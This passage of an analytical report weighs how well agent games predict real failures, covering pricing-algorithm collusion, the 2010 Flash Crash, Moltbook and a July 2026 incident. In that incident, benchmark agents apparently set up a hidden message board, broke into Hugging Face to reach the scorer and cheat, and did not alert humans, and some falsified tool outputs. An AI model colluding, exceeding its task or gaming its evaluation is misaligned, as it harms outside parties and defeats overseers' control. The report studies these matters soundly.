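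They also tested conditions under which retaliation cannot work. When the programs gave much less weight to future profits (δ = 0.35), the profit gain fell to 16%, and rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available option could account for about 12 of those 16 percentage points. Programs with no memory of past prices also made only modest gains.

### Slow learning and failed experiments

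With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. Two shops that repriced every five minutes would need about eight years to reach that point, and two that repriced daily would need more than 2,300. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. Their own test only partly supports the second point. When they matched each trained program with an unfamiliar partner, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, which can still mean tens of thousands of periods.

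Another objection is that the result depends on the choice of program. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence of widespread Q-learning in commercial pricing. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven other learning programs in a more competitive market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Of the 21 pairings that didn't include a program called UCB, 20 ended up near the competitive price after ten million periods. When two copies of UCB, which favours options it is still uncertain about, were paired, they stayed close to the highest price allowed. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, reports that Asker and colleagues found that it matters whether a program also learns from the profits it would have made at prices it didn't charge. Q-learning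 ignores those profits because it updates only its estimate for the price it charged.

The most fundamental objection is that the programs may keep prices high only because they haven't learned that a lower price would earn more, which would not be collusion. Suppose a program tries a low price just as its rival tries an even lower one. It earns little and records a low estimate for that price. If its random experiments then die out, it may never try the low price again, even after the rival returns to 1.78 and undercutting would be profitable. Both programs can get stuck at high prices this way without either retaliating against the other. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls this "spurious" collusion, as opposed to "genuine" collusion, which relies on rewards and punishments, and traces the argument to Abada and Lambin. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026)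 lists two of the conditions that produce it as too little experimentation and updating the estimate for only the chosen action.

The forced price cuts answer this objection fairly well for Calvano's main configuration. Undercutting was almost never profitable once the rival had responded, so the programs weren't missing an easy profit. This answer doesn't cover every simulation with high prices, or even all of Calvano's. When one seller entered and left the market at random, the average gain fell below 60%, retaliation was mild, and a sizable fraction of price cuts were profitable.

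Customers pay too much whether the collusion is spurious or genuine, but the remedies differ. Spurious collusion would end if the algorithms experimented more, and firms have their own reasons to replace software that misses easy profits. Genuine collusion is profitable for every seller involved, so none of them has a reason to end it.

### Language models as sellers

The objection about speed is weaker for language models because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into Calvano's market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention the demand formula, collusion or retaliation. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

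Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. Agents whose instructions repeated the importance of profit earned close to monopoly profits. The other version encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Agents given that version charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and their average profit works out to a gain of 55%. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones should make retaliation less of a deterrent, but it barely changed the average price.

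To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. The experiment shows that the written plans affect the price, and it is better evidence than a model's explanation after the fact. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war, so concern about price wars can be only part of the cause.

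The evidence of retaliation is also weaker than for Q-learning. In runs with the profit-focused instructions, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent's own price was about 0.01 lower in the next period. With the other instructions, it was about 0.002 lower. These figures average over ordinary price movements, and an agent might respond much more strongly to a large cut. Forcing a price cut, as Calvano did, would test retaliation more directly.

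In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused instructions. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive 1.47, but the average profit corresponded to a gain of only about 43%. The gain would have been 89% if both sellers had steadily charged 1.79, so prices must have varied widely between runs, between sellers or over time. High prices can still occur with a newer model. But "near-monopoly profits" describes GPT-4 with one set of instructions, and GPT-5.2 with those same instructions earned less than GPT-4 had with the more competitive ones.

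Lee's experiment, published in October 2026, covers more models and larger markets. It uses the same demand formula with four sellers, and each market ran 20 times for 200 periods. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers and kept their reasoning to a minimum, so the results may not apply to the providers' best models.

| Study | Sellers | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Two Q-learning programs | 85% |
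| Calvano and colleagues | Four Q-learning programs | 56% |
| Fish and colleagues | Two GPT-4 agents, instructions that mention lower prices | 55% |
| Fish and colleagues | Two GPT-5.2 agents, profit-focused instructions | 43% |
| Lee | Four Claude Haiku 4.5 agents | 79% |
| Lee | Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents | 72% |
| Lee | Four DeepSeek Flash agents | 24% |
| Lee | Four GPT-5 nano agents | None |

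In the last row, the GPT agents' prices drifted above the monopoly price, and the agents lost so many customers that their extra profit disappeared. This was not a good deal for customers, but a regulator who measured harm by profit gain alone would class this market with the competitive ones.

Lee also tested markets that mixed different models. On average, these were no less collusive than uniform markets, and only the market with one seller from each provider had a significantly lower gain than the average uniform market. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, tended to make a market more collusive. But once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts, and it earned the least of the three models that kept prices profitably high. This is hard to reconcile with a simple explanation in which the threat of retaliation keeps every seller from undercutting.

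Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion about mixed markets in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. In a similar game with the open model DeepSeek-R1, two agents with long-term goals raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was 10% when one of the two had only short-term goals, and 7% when one was given less of the market's price history. It was only 2 to 8% when an agent played against a Q-learning program. But it was still 21% when a larger version of the model was paired with a smaller one, and the larger one set a high price that the smaller one followed.

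The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they varied different things. Sellers that buy models from different companies may still share goals, data and a tendency to avoid price wars. The evidence for encouraging firms to use different vendors is therefore weak, even though some other differences between sellers did lower prices.

The number of sellers also matters, though its effect is not linear. Keppo and colleagues found that prices rose 36% with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Lee's four Claude agents, by contrast, kept most of the monopoly gain.

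How a firm sets up a model to choose prices can matter as much as which model it uses. When Bichler and colleagues showed agents the full record of both sellers' prices and asked for a new price every period, the agents kept prices high, even in the market where the cheapest seller makes all the sales. Prices were competitive when the agents instead received occasional summaries of their own profits and replied with a set of probabilities, from which ordinary software drew the prices.

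Evidence is mixed on whether telling agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that such an instruction affected GPT-5-mini. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in a different kind of market, in which prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it but outside enforcement did.

### What happened at German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record shows which stations adopted it or when. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from each station's price history. They looked for structural breaks, which are dates when markers of algorithmic pricing, such as how often a station changes its price, shifted abruptly. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software spread, which suggests that they reflect its adoption.

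Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't would be misleading, because a station whose local competition was already weakening might be more likely to buy it, and its margin would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A headquarters decision affects stations in both more and less competitive local markets, so it is less likely to reflect conditions in any one of them. The method still assumes that headquarters didn't change anything else about pricing at the same time.

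The figures that risk reports cite come from the 2020 working paper, in which Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted and rose by 28% when both did. Revised versions from December 2020 and January 2021 keep the pattern, but their abstracts no longer give the 9%. In the published article, margins in two-station markets also rose only when both stations had adopted. A report that quotes the 28% or 9% should cite the original working paper, not the journal article.

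A 28% rise in the margin raises the price by much less than 28%. If a station made 8 cents on a litre that sold for €1.40 (invented figures), its margin would rise to about 10.2 cents and its price would rise by 1.6%.

If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, the stations without competitors should have gained as well. They didn't, which points to a change in competition. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the study's authors, concludes cautiously that adoption "may have softened competition".

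The study does not identify the software that any station used, so it can't show whether the programs learned to collude. The programs at both stations might have learned to retaliate against price cuts, as in the simulation by Calvano and colleagues. But a manager could also have programmed each station to match any price cut within minutes, which would make undercutting pointless without any learning. If the two stations bought their software from the same supplier, that software might have coordinated their prices. Or both programs might have relied on wrong estimates of how many drivers would switch for a cheaper price, an error that Calvano and colleagues mention as a known source of high prices in older software. A gradual rise in margins would fit learning better than a fixed rule, but it would also fit a manager adjusting the settings month by month.

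### Where the evidence agrees

The table separates the claims that the three kinds of evidence share from those that only the experiments have tested.

| Claim | Q-learning simulations | Language models in the laboratory | Petrol stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated pricing can raise prices | Yes, though several other learning programs end up competitive | Yes, with large differences between models and set-ups | Yes, measured by margins |
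| The effect is larger when rivals use similar systems | Programs of one type in the main results | Supported for some differences, not for a change of vendor | Yes: no change when only one of two stations adopts |
| Retaliation keeps prices high | Yes, in forced price cuts | Partly | Untested |
| The programs find high prices without help or communication | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Untested |

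The second row is the most impressive agreement because it concerns a specific pattern rather than high prices in general. But the pattern isn't universal. Lee cites a field study by Brown and MacKay in which prices rose for all sellers when only some had faster pricing technology. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) adds that adoption rarely covers a whole market, so the case with the largest effect may be uncommon.

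The petrol data fit the simulation, but they did not confirm a prediction, because the software spread in 2017, before Calvano and colleagues published. The data also fit several theories economists already had about how competition might weaken when pricing is fast and observable.

The sizes don't match very well either. The most common shared price in Calvano's simulation, 1.78, gives a margin of 0.78 per unit, 66% above the competitive margin of 0.47. The working paper's largest figure for the rise in petrol margins is 28%. The gap may not reflect a flaw in the simulation. The products differ, for example, and stations may already have been charging more than the competitive price before they adopted the algorithms. But a forecast of the rise in petrol margins based on the simulation would have been more than double the working paper's largest figure.

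Calvano and colleagues cite a review of experiments with people, which found that sellers often colluded tacitly in pairs, rarely in groups of three, and almost never in larger groups. In some newer experiments, though, groups of three or four people did about as well as the programs. High prices are therefore not unique to software, and when a firm replaces a human manager with a pricing program, the manager may have been colluding tacitly too.

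There is still no field evidence on pricing by language models. Keppo and colleagues say that real deployments are too recent to have produced large-scale public data, although airlines including Delta have begun to use generative AI in pricing. The petrol study doesn't provide this evidence, because the stations adopted their software years before GPT-4 was available.

### What courts and regulators have relied on

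Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors. When independent programs reach high prices without communicating, there is no agreement to find, so the situation economists simulate is the one existing law handles worst. Most cases that reach court instead concern competitors that share a software supplier and feed it their data.

In one of these cases, a US appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled on 29 July 2026 that guests of Atlantic City casino hotels could pursue their claim. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026), the guests allege that the hotels gave private data on room rates and occupancy to a program called Rainmaker and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Room rates allegedly rose even as occupancy fell. The court compared the alleged arrangement to a person collecting every firm's confidential pricing strategy and then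 telling each firm what to charge. It found the claim plausible, which doesn't establish that the hotels colluded.

The litigation over RealPage's rent software is similar. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that the US Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and that a federal court let a group of states pursue their own claims. The department advises companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go.

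Keppo and colleagues say their experiment supports the theory behind the RealPage case, because prices fell when one agent had less data. The support is indirect because their agents differed in how much of a rival's past pricing they could see, whereas the RealPage case concerns landlords who allegedly pooled private information through one company. The government had also brought its case before the experiment appeared.

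Simulations have influenced warnings more than rulings. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior Justice Department official who spoke in 2025 of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". That fairly describes what the simulations show to be possible, but the department's cases so far involve companies that chose to share a tool.

The Business Index's *Why 24 US States Want to Ban the Algorithms Setting Your Prices* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that a ban has taken effect in Maryland and that 24 states are considering further laws. "Algorithmic pricing" can also mean charging each customer a different price, which has nothing to do with collusion between sellers, so the number of states doesn't measure the simulations' influence. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an article on an AI-assisted news site, reports that European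 Commission guidelines of September 2026 treat pricing algorithms shared by firms as possible support for a finding of collective dominance, in which several firms hold market power together.

There is no clear example of a court or regulator imposing a pricing rule based on simulations alone. Calvano and colleagues suggest using simulations to investigate suspected collusion instead. An authority could demand a firm's actual program, run it in a simulated copy of the firm's market, and force price cuts to see whether the program retaliates. Investigators can't do that with a human manager. The test would also avoid the main weakness of the petrol study, because the authority would know exactly which program it was examining.

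To test a pricing system that uses a language model, the authority would need the whole system. Bichler and colleagues got high or competitive prices depending on what information the agent received and how it replied, so a test of only the model and its prompt could clear a system that keeps prices high in use. Asking the model whether it would cause collusion can't replace testing the system. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the response was no.

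## What incidents and deployed agents add

An incident is a failure in a system that people were actually using or testing, so nobody has to argue that the setting was realistic. One well-documented incident establishes that such a failure can happen. It is much weaker evidence of how often the failure happens, because investigators rarely know how often similar systems ran without trouble, and they mostly hear about failures that were large or sudden enough to notice. It is also hard to establish why the failure happened, because an incident happens once, under a mix of conditions that nobody varied.

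### The 2010 Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value (CNN Money, 2010). That autumn, two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint reconstruction, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*, their study of the trading records.

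According to the regulators, a large investment firm set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. It used an algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling too. Their trades added to the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In a simplified example, if two programs pass one contract back and forth 100 times, the algorithm sells nine more contracts, although no new buyer has appeared.

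The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which prices stabilised and began to recover.

High-frequency traders rapidly resold the same contracts to each other during the crash, but this "hot potato" effect, the crash's best-known detail, can't explain how the crash began. The futures fell by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* dates the start of the burst of reselling to 2:45:13, only 15 seconds before the pause.

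The large order doesn't fully explain the crash either. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the reconstruction, notes that the algorithm sold half of its contracts after 2:45, while the E-mini was recovering. Berman's explanation is that the order gradually changed how other participants traded. People also contributed to the crash. In interviews, trading firms said they pulled back because they were hitting their risk limits or suspected their price data were wrong. Procter & Gamble shares fell 36%, partly because too few buyers came forward when the shares were down 23%.

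Accounts of the high-frequency traders' role differ. Berman reports that 17 such firms accounted for 40 to 50% of the dollar volume in shares, about the same as on the surrounding days, and that they "did ride that wave down" without directly causing it. An earlier version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile. The abstract of the published version reports only that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell, which sounds more reassuring. Both findings can be true, since a trading rule that is harmless on a calm day may do damage in a falling market.

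Menkveld and Yueshen propose another cause in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. Some traders normally keep prices aligned across markets by buying in one and selling in another. If they stop, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in a single market. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". An INSEAD Knowledge article about the study adds that the shares whose prices first diverged between markets were also the first to crash.

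### What risk reports take from the crash

Hammond and colleagues use the crash to illustrate feedback loops that run faster than people can react, and the reconstructions support this. They add that such problems could become much worse if a handful of AI models made decisions for a vast number of agents. The crash provides little evidence for that claim, because the reconstructions describe different firms and programs reacting to one another, not copies of one program. Hammond and colleagues also attribute a nearly eightfold rise in trading volume to high-frequency algorithms. That is hard to reconcile with Berman's figures for shares, which show high-frequency firms' activity rising only in proportion to everyone else's.

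Later papers extend the analogy. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adapts the same case study, so it adds no independent evidence. It acknowledges that the traders used algorithms rather than AI agents, then predicts that autonomous agents would "likely" have more flexible ways to exploit such a situation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of human control, on the grounds that automated trading had spread over several years. But a five-second pause halted the fall in the E-mini, so the crash is better evidence for installing emergency stops than for the claim that people will lose the ability to use them.

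*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) draws the narrower lesson that participants can each behave correctly given their inputs and still amplify a shock together. Language-model agents could plausibly fail in the same way, though we can't tell from the crash how often they would.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

The best-documented incident involving language-model agents took place in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a test program through one specified weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they shared an internal software store, and some found they could leave messages for each other there. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

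Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

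We can estimate some rates for this incident. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, those on the board made up at most 6% of them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Finding the board therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, though agents already looking for ways to cheat were also more likely to find it. Neither percentage can be applied to deployed agents, which rarely spend days on hacking tests.

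METR inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scoring system or direct access to it, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. For about 60%, learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive. Many agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had not turned that check on, so they could have cheated without attacking anyone.

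Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

These motive figures are less certain than the message counts. An AI system sorted the reasoning into categories, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully. It ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, and METR warns that the system often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

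The cause is also uncertain. METR says that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating and that the shared store led them to find each other. A researcher said OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months. OpenAI could test METR's two explanations by rerunning the benchmark in a sealed environment, first without the impossible tasks and then without the shared store.

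### Whether any game had pointed to this

The pricing games come closest, because they show agents cooperating at the expense of people outside the group. Hammond and colleagues also cite two older experiments with agents that learned by trial and error. Baker and colleagues found that agents playing a simple game of hide-and-seek developed sophisticated tool use and coordination, and Blumenkamp and Prorok observed an agent learning to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. These results made it more plausible that agents would develop collective behaviour nobody had programmed, but they did not show agents finding a channel they were not supposed to have and using it to undermine their own test.

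| Feature | Most stylised games | The July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | A few moves on a list | Anything the agents could do with software tools |
| Communication | None, or a channel provided by the experimenters | A message board that the agents set up |
| Shared interest | Often mixed with competition for a resource or customers | Many agents wanted to defeat the same scoring system |
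| Number of agents | Usually between 2 and 50 | About 1,200 on the board |
| What the designers wanted | Cooperation, except in pricing games | Agents working separately |

The first row describes a limit built into stylised games. If an agent can only choose how many fish to catch, researchers can't find out whether it would prefer to break into the office where the catches are recorded. Adding a discussion phase doesn't solve this, because the agents still can't act on anything except the lake.

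Public goods games gave a partial hint of how the agents would behave. Sharing a discovery on the message board used up an agent's budget and mostly helped others, so purely selfish agents would have read the board and contributed little. METR noticed no such free-riding, and some agents even risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. This fits the earlier finding that some language models contribute about as much to a common pot as people do. But the agents' generosity to each other made the attack more effective, whereas researchers usually treat high contributions as a good result.

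OpenAI had a more specific warning from its own systems. METR reports that agents were already exchanging messages through the same store on 26 June, and that their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were communicating again by the next day. Even so, one of the investigators published a post called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

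### A social network for agents, with people behind it

Researchers can also study agents in open use without waiting for an incident. The largest such population so far is on Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents there appeared to have founded a religion and declared hostility to humanity. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), an early study of a public archive of the site, states that the archive contains no human-generated content, but *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found daily rhythms in the same archive that matched human operators' time zones.

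Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure the human influence. The study covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so Li reasoned that an agent acting alone would post regularly and that a human giving it orders would disrupt the rhythm. For each agent with at least five posts, Li calculated

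CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

Li classed the 15.3% of agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced, and left the rest unclassified. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The 15.3% is probably too low. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and, with no human involved, posts with probability p each time. Its CoV would then be √(1 − p). If it posted one time in ten, its CoV would be about 0.95, close to the human-influenced range, and it would have to post more than three times in four to count as autonomous. The method can also count human-directed agents as autonomous, because a person can schedule spam at regular intervals. Li included fewer than a fifth of the agents, because the rest had posted too rarely.

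Li's main check relies on a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li compares with 36.9% overall. This supports a link between irregular timing and attentive operators, though Li doesn't explain why the 36.9% is so much lower than the 54.8% in the main results.

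Evidence other than timing also points to human involvement. Li reports that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, and cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people bypassing the site's checks to run spam campaigns. Anyone who treats Moltbook as a sample of independent agents will therefore greatly overestimate the sample size and mistake some human behaviour for AI behaviour.

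*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from over 120,000 agent profiles on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, across 40 days. The most useful Moltbook figure for readers of game results may be that only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocated, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms. In a repeated game, the same agents meet every round and can reward or punish each other, which agents on Moltbook rarely had the chance to do. Agents that trade or share a server may meet far more often, but forum data can't show how often.

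### Records that would make game results checkable

Estimating how often agents fail requires a count of their interactions as well as their failures. In the invented booking game, ten agents overloaded the server in 70% of rounds, compared with 38% for coin flips. Suppose a real operator records 80 overloads in a month. That total matches the game's rate if ten agents competed for the server in about 115 minutes of the month, and the coin-flip rate if they competed in about 210. An operator that logs only overloads can't tell which rate is right.

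The failure log should include failures that harmed nobody, such as the messages of 26 June, and it should note which model each agent ran on and whether a person had prompted the action. Otherwise, researchers have to infer these facts afterwards, as Li did from posting times and the petrol-price researchers did from price changes. The agents must also be unable to alter the log. METR found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, although the cases it found were small tests.

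A common format for records also matters. After the Flash Crash, regulators assembled the E-mini data within weeks because a single exchange held all of it. The data on shares took three months because every exchange kept its records differently. Berman used this experience to argue for a consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders across all markets. Companies that run agents on each other's systems could agree on a similar shared record before an incident occurs.

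Finally, researchers should publish their predictions before they see the records. In *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”*, Lee, Cheng and Koh say that the events of 6 May matched a type of crash they had seen in earlier market simulations. They may be right, but they made the comparison afterwards, when they knew which pattern to look for. A prediction for the booking agents could name the model version and the server, forecast overloads in 60 to 80% of the minutes when ten agents compete, and state that a figure below 50% would be evidence against the game.

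## How far a game result should change a forecast

An airline about to open its server to booking agents has no records of overloads. It has the result of the booking game, in which the agents overloaded the server, and some prior opinion about whether real agents will do the same. The airline can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how much the game should change that opinion.

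### One failure in one game

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the airline gives a 20% chance to the claim that the agents will overload its server at least once a week during their first year. The odds are then 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The airline judges that the game would produce frequent overloads with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. Multiplying the odds by this ratio raises them to about 0.32, and the probability rises from 20% to about 24%.

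These figures are invented. The 0.7 matters most, and it is high because ten agents competing for six places without a queue will often overload a server whatever the agents are like. Even if the agents overloaded the server every time the claim was true, the ratio could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. A reader should therefore estimate how likely the agents were to fail even if the claim were false before considering how badly they did.

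A game without overloads would have changed the forecast more. Its ratio would be 0.1 ÷ 0.3, which lowers the forecast from 20% to about 8%. Readers may seldom see such a result, because a game in which nothing goes wrong is less interesting to publish. Suppose a team tried three independent versions of the game and published one that had overloads. The team would have at least one such game to publish 99.9% of the time if the claim was true and 97.3% of the time if it was false. The ratio drops to 1.03, so the published result should raise the forecast only from 20% to 20.4%.

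### Ten failures that may count as one

Likelihood ratios multiply when results are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the claim was true would learn nothing about one game's result from another's. Ten independent failures have a combined ratio of (0.9 ÷ 0.7)¹⁰, or about 12.3, which raises the forecast from 20% to about 76%.

Ten papers that used the same model and prompt might fall far short of this. If the first result determined the other nine, all ten together would still justify only 24%.

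A shared flaw can do more damage than repetition. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one sentence in a shared prompt makes the agents so eager that every game fails. Without that flaw, each game fails independently, with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. A single game then fails with the same overall probabilities as before, 0.9 and 0.7. For ten failures in a row, however, the probabilities are

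0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.554 if the claim is true, and

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.500 if it is false.

The ratio is only 1.11, so ten failures justify a forecast of 22%, which is lower than the forecast after one failure. The flaw would make every game fail, so ten failures in a row mostly raise the suspicion that the flaw is present. If one of the ten games had gone well, that would have ruled out the flaw, and the other nine failures would have raised the forecast to about 98%. Real flaws rarely make every game fail, so the jump would be smaller in practice, but a mixed record can still be much better evidence than a uniform one.

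The starting opinion matters too, as the table shows.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Forecast from 5% | Forecast from 20% | Forecast from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One game without a failure | 0.33 | 2% | 8% | 25% |
| One failure, picked from three attempts | 1.03 | 5% | 20% | 51% |
| Ten failures, with a possible shared flaw | 1.11 | 6% | 22% | 53% |
| One failure | 1.29 | 6% | 24% | 56% |
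| Ten independent failures | 12.3 | 39% | 76% | 93% |

Population biologists faced a similar problem. Their equations all simplified nature, and they wanted to know which conclusions came from the simplifications. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed treating one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. Levins called a conclusion robust if it followed from all of them.

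Agreement between simplified models supports a result only if the models' false assumptions are independent. Levins gives the example of a claim that populations with a high natural growth rate are smaller on average. Two quite different models supported it, but only because both made the same questionable assumption that a high growth rate also speeds up the crash when a population gets too large. Adding a term for outside predators to the simpler model could reverse the result.

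Researchers can easily change the model or the story in an agent game, and many do. But most of these games still have a short list of actions, payoffs in points, and a fixed group that meets every round. If one of these features causes the agents' failures, testing ten more models won't reveal it.

The philosophers Orzack and Sober raised the more basic objection that if every model in a set is false, their agreement is no evidence that the shared conclusion is true. Weisberg (2005) answers in *Robustness Analysis* with an example about pesticides. In the simplest equations for predators and prey, the average number of predators divided by the average number of prey is rb ÷ m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and m is the death rate of the predators. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the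 prey increase relative to their predators. This result still holds when the modeller adds a limit on prey numbers, although the endless population cycles of the simplest model disappear.

Weisberg concedes that agreement between models does not by itself confirm anything about real animals. The agreement identifies a conditional claim that, other things equal, a system with a certain structure will produce a certain result. Confidence that this claim holds in nature comes from the past success of equations like those in the models at describing populations. Anyone who applies the claim must still check that the structure is present and that nothing else overrides its effect.

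The best candidate for such a claim among the agent games comes from the Tokyo experiments. Other things equal, agents that run on one model and receive the same arbitrary number make more similar choices than agents that receive different numbers. The group found this when agents decided whether to participate and when they chose between two servers. One laboratory ran both experiments, so the results are not fully independent. An airline would also have to check that its agents share such inputs, and that their travellers' different plans don't make their choices differ anyway.

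### Games that could have come out otherwise

A likelihood ratio is large when the result would have been surprising if the claim were false. *Experimental Localism and External Validity* (Guala, 2003) bases its account of laboratory evidence on this idea, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test. Applying a laboratory result to the field is reasoning by analogy. Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, so Guala considers an analogy good when the resemblance would be very unlikely unless the same kind of mechanism operated in both places.

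The ambulance experiment fails this test badly, because its opposed conventions made a clash almost certain whether or not real cars will ever have the problem. The Tokyo participation task did much better, because groups with a shared identifier would have been unanimous far less often if the agents had ignored the identifier. Its result is strong evidence about what drove the choices in that task, but not yet about how an airline's server would behave.

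A specific pattern is also stronger evidence than a general one. Many things can raise petrol margins, but fewer would raise them only when both of two neighbouring stations adopt pricing software. But the likelihood ratio depends on which explanations one compares. It is close to 1 between learned retaliation and a fixed rule to match price cuts, because both would produce the pattern.

Theory can reduce the need for repeated experiments. Cartwright (2011) points out that one good measurement of an electron's charge is enough to generalise to all electrons, while bird colour generalises only sometimes and causal relations are "dicey". The difference depends on whether we have a reason to expect the result to carry over. For capacity-sharing games, part of that reason comes from Brian Arthur's argument that if everyone forecasts an empty bar, they will all go and fill it. The same argument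 applies to servers. It supports a prediction of crowding where agents share a forecasting rule and a history, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### The same agents in a different environment

Economists who experiment on students have to argue that traders would behave similarly. An airline that tests booking agents can often skip this step because it can run the game with the same model that will request its seats, an advantage few experiments on people have.

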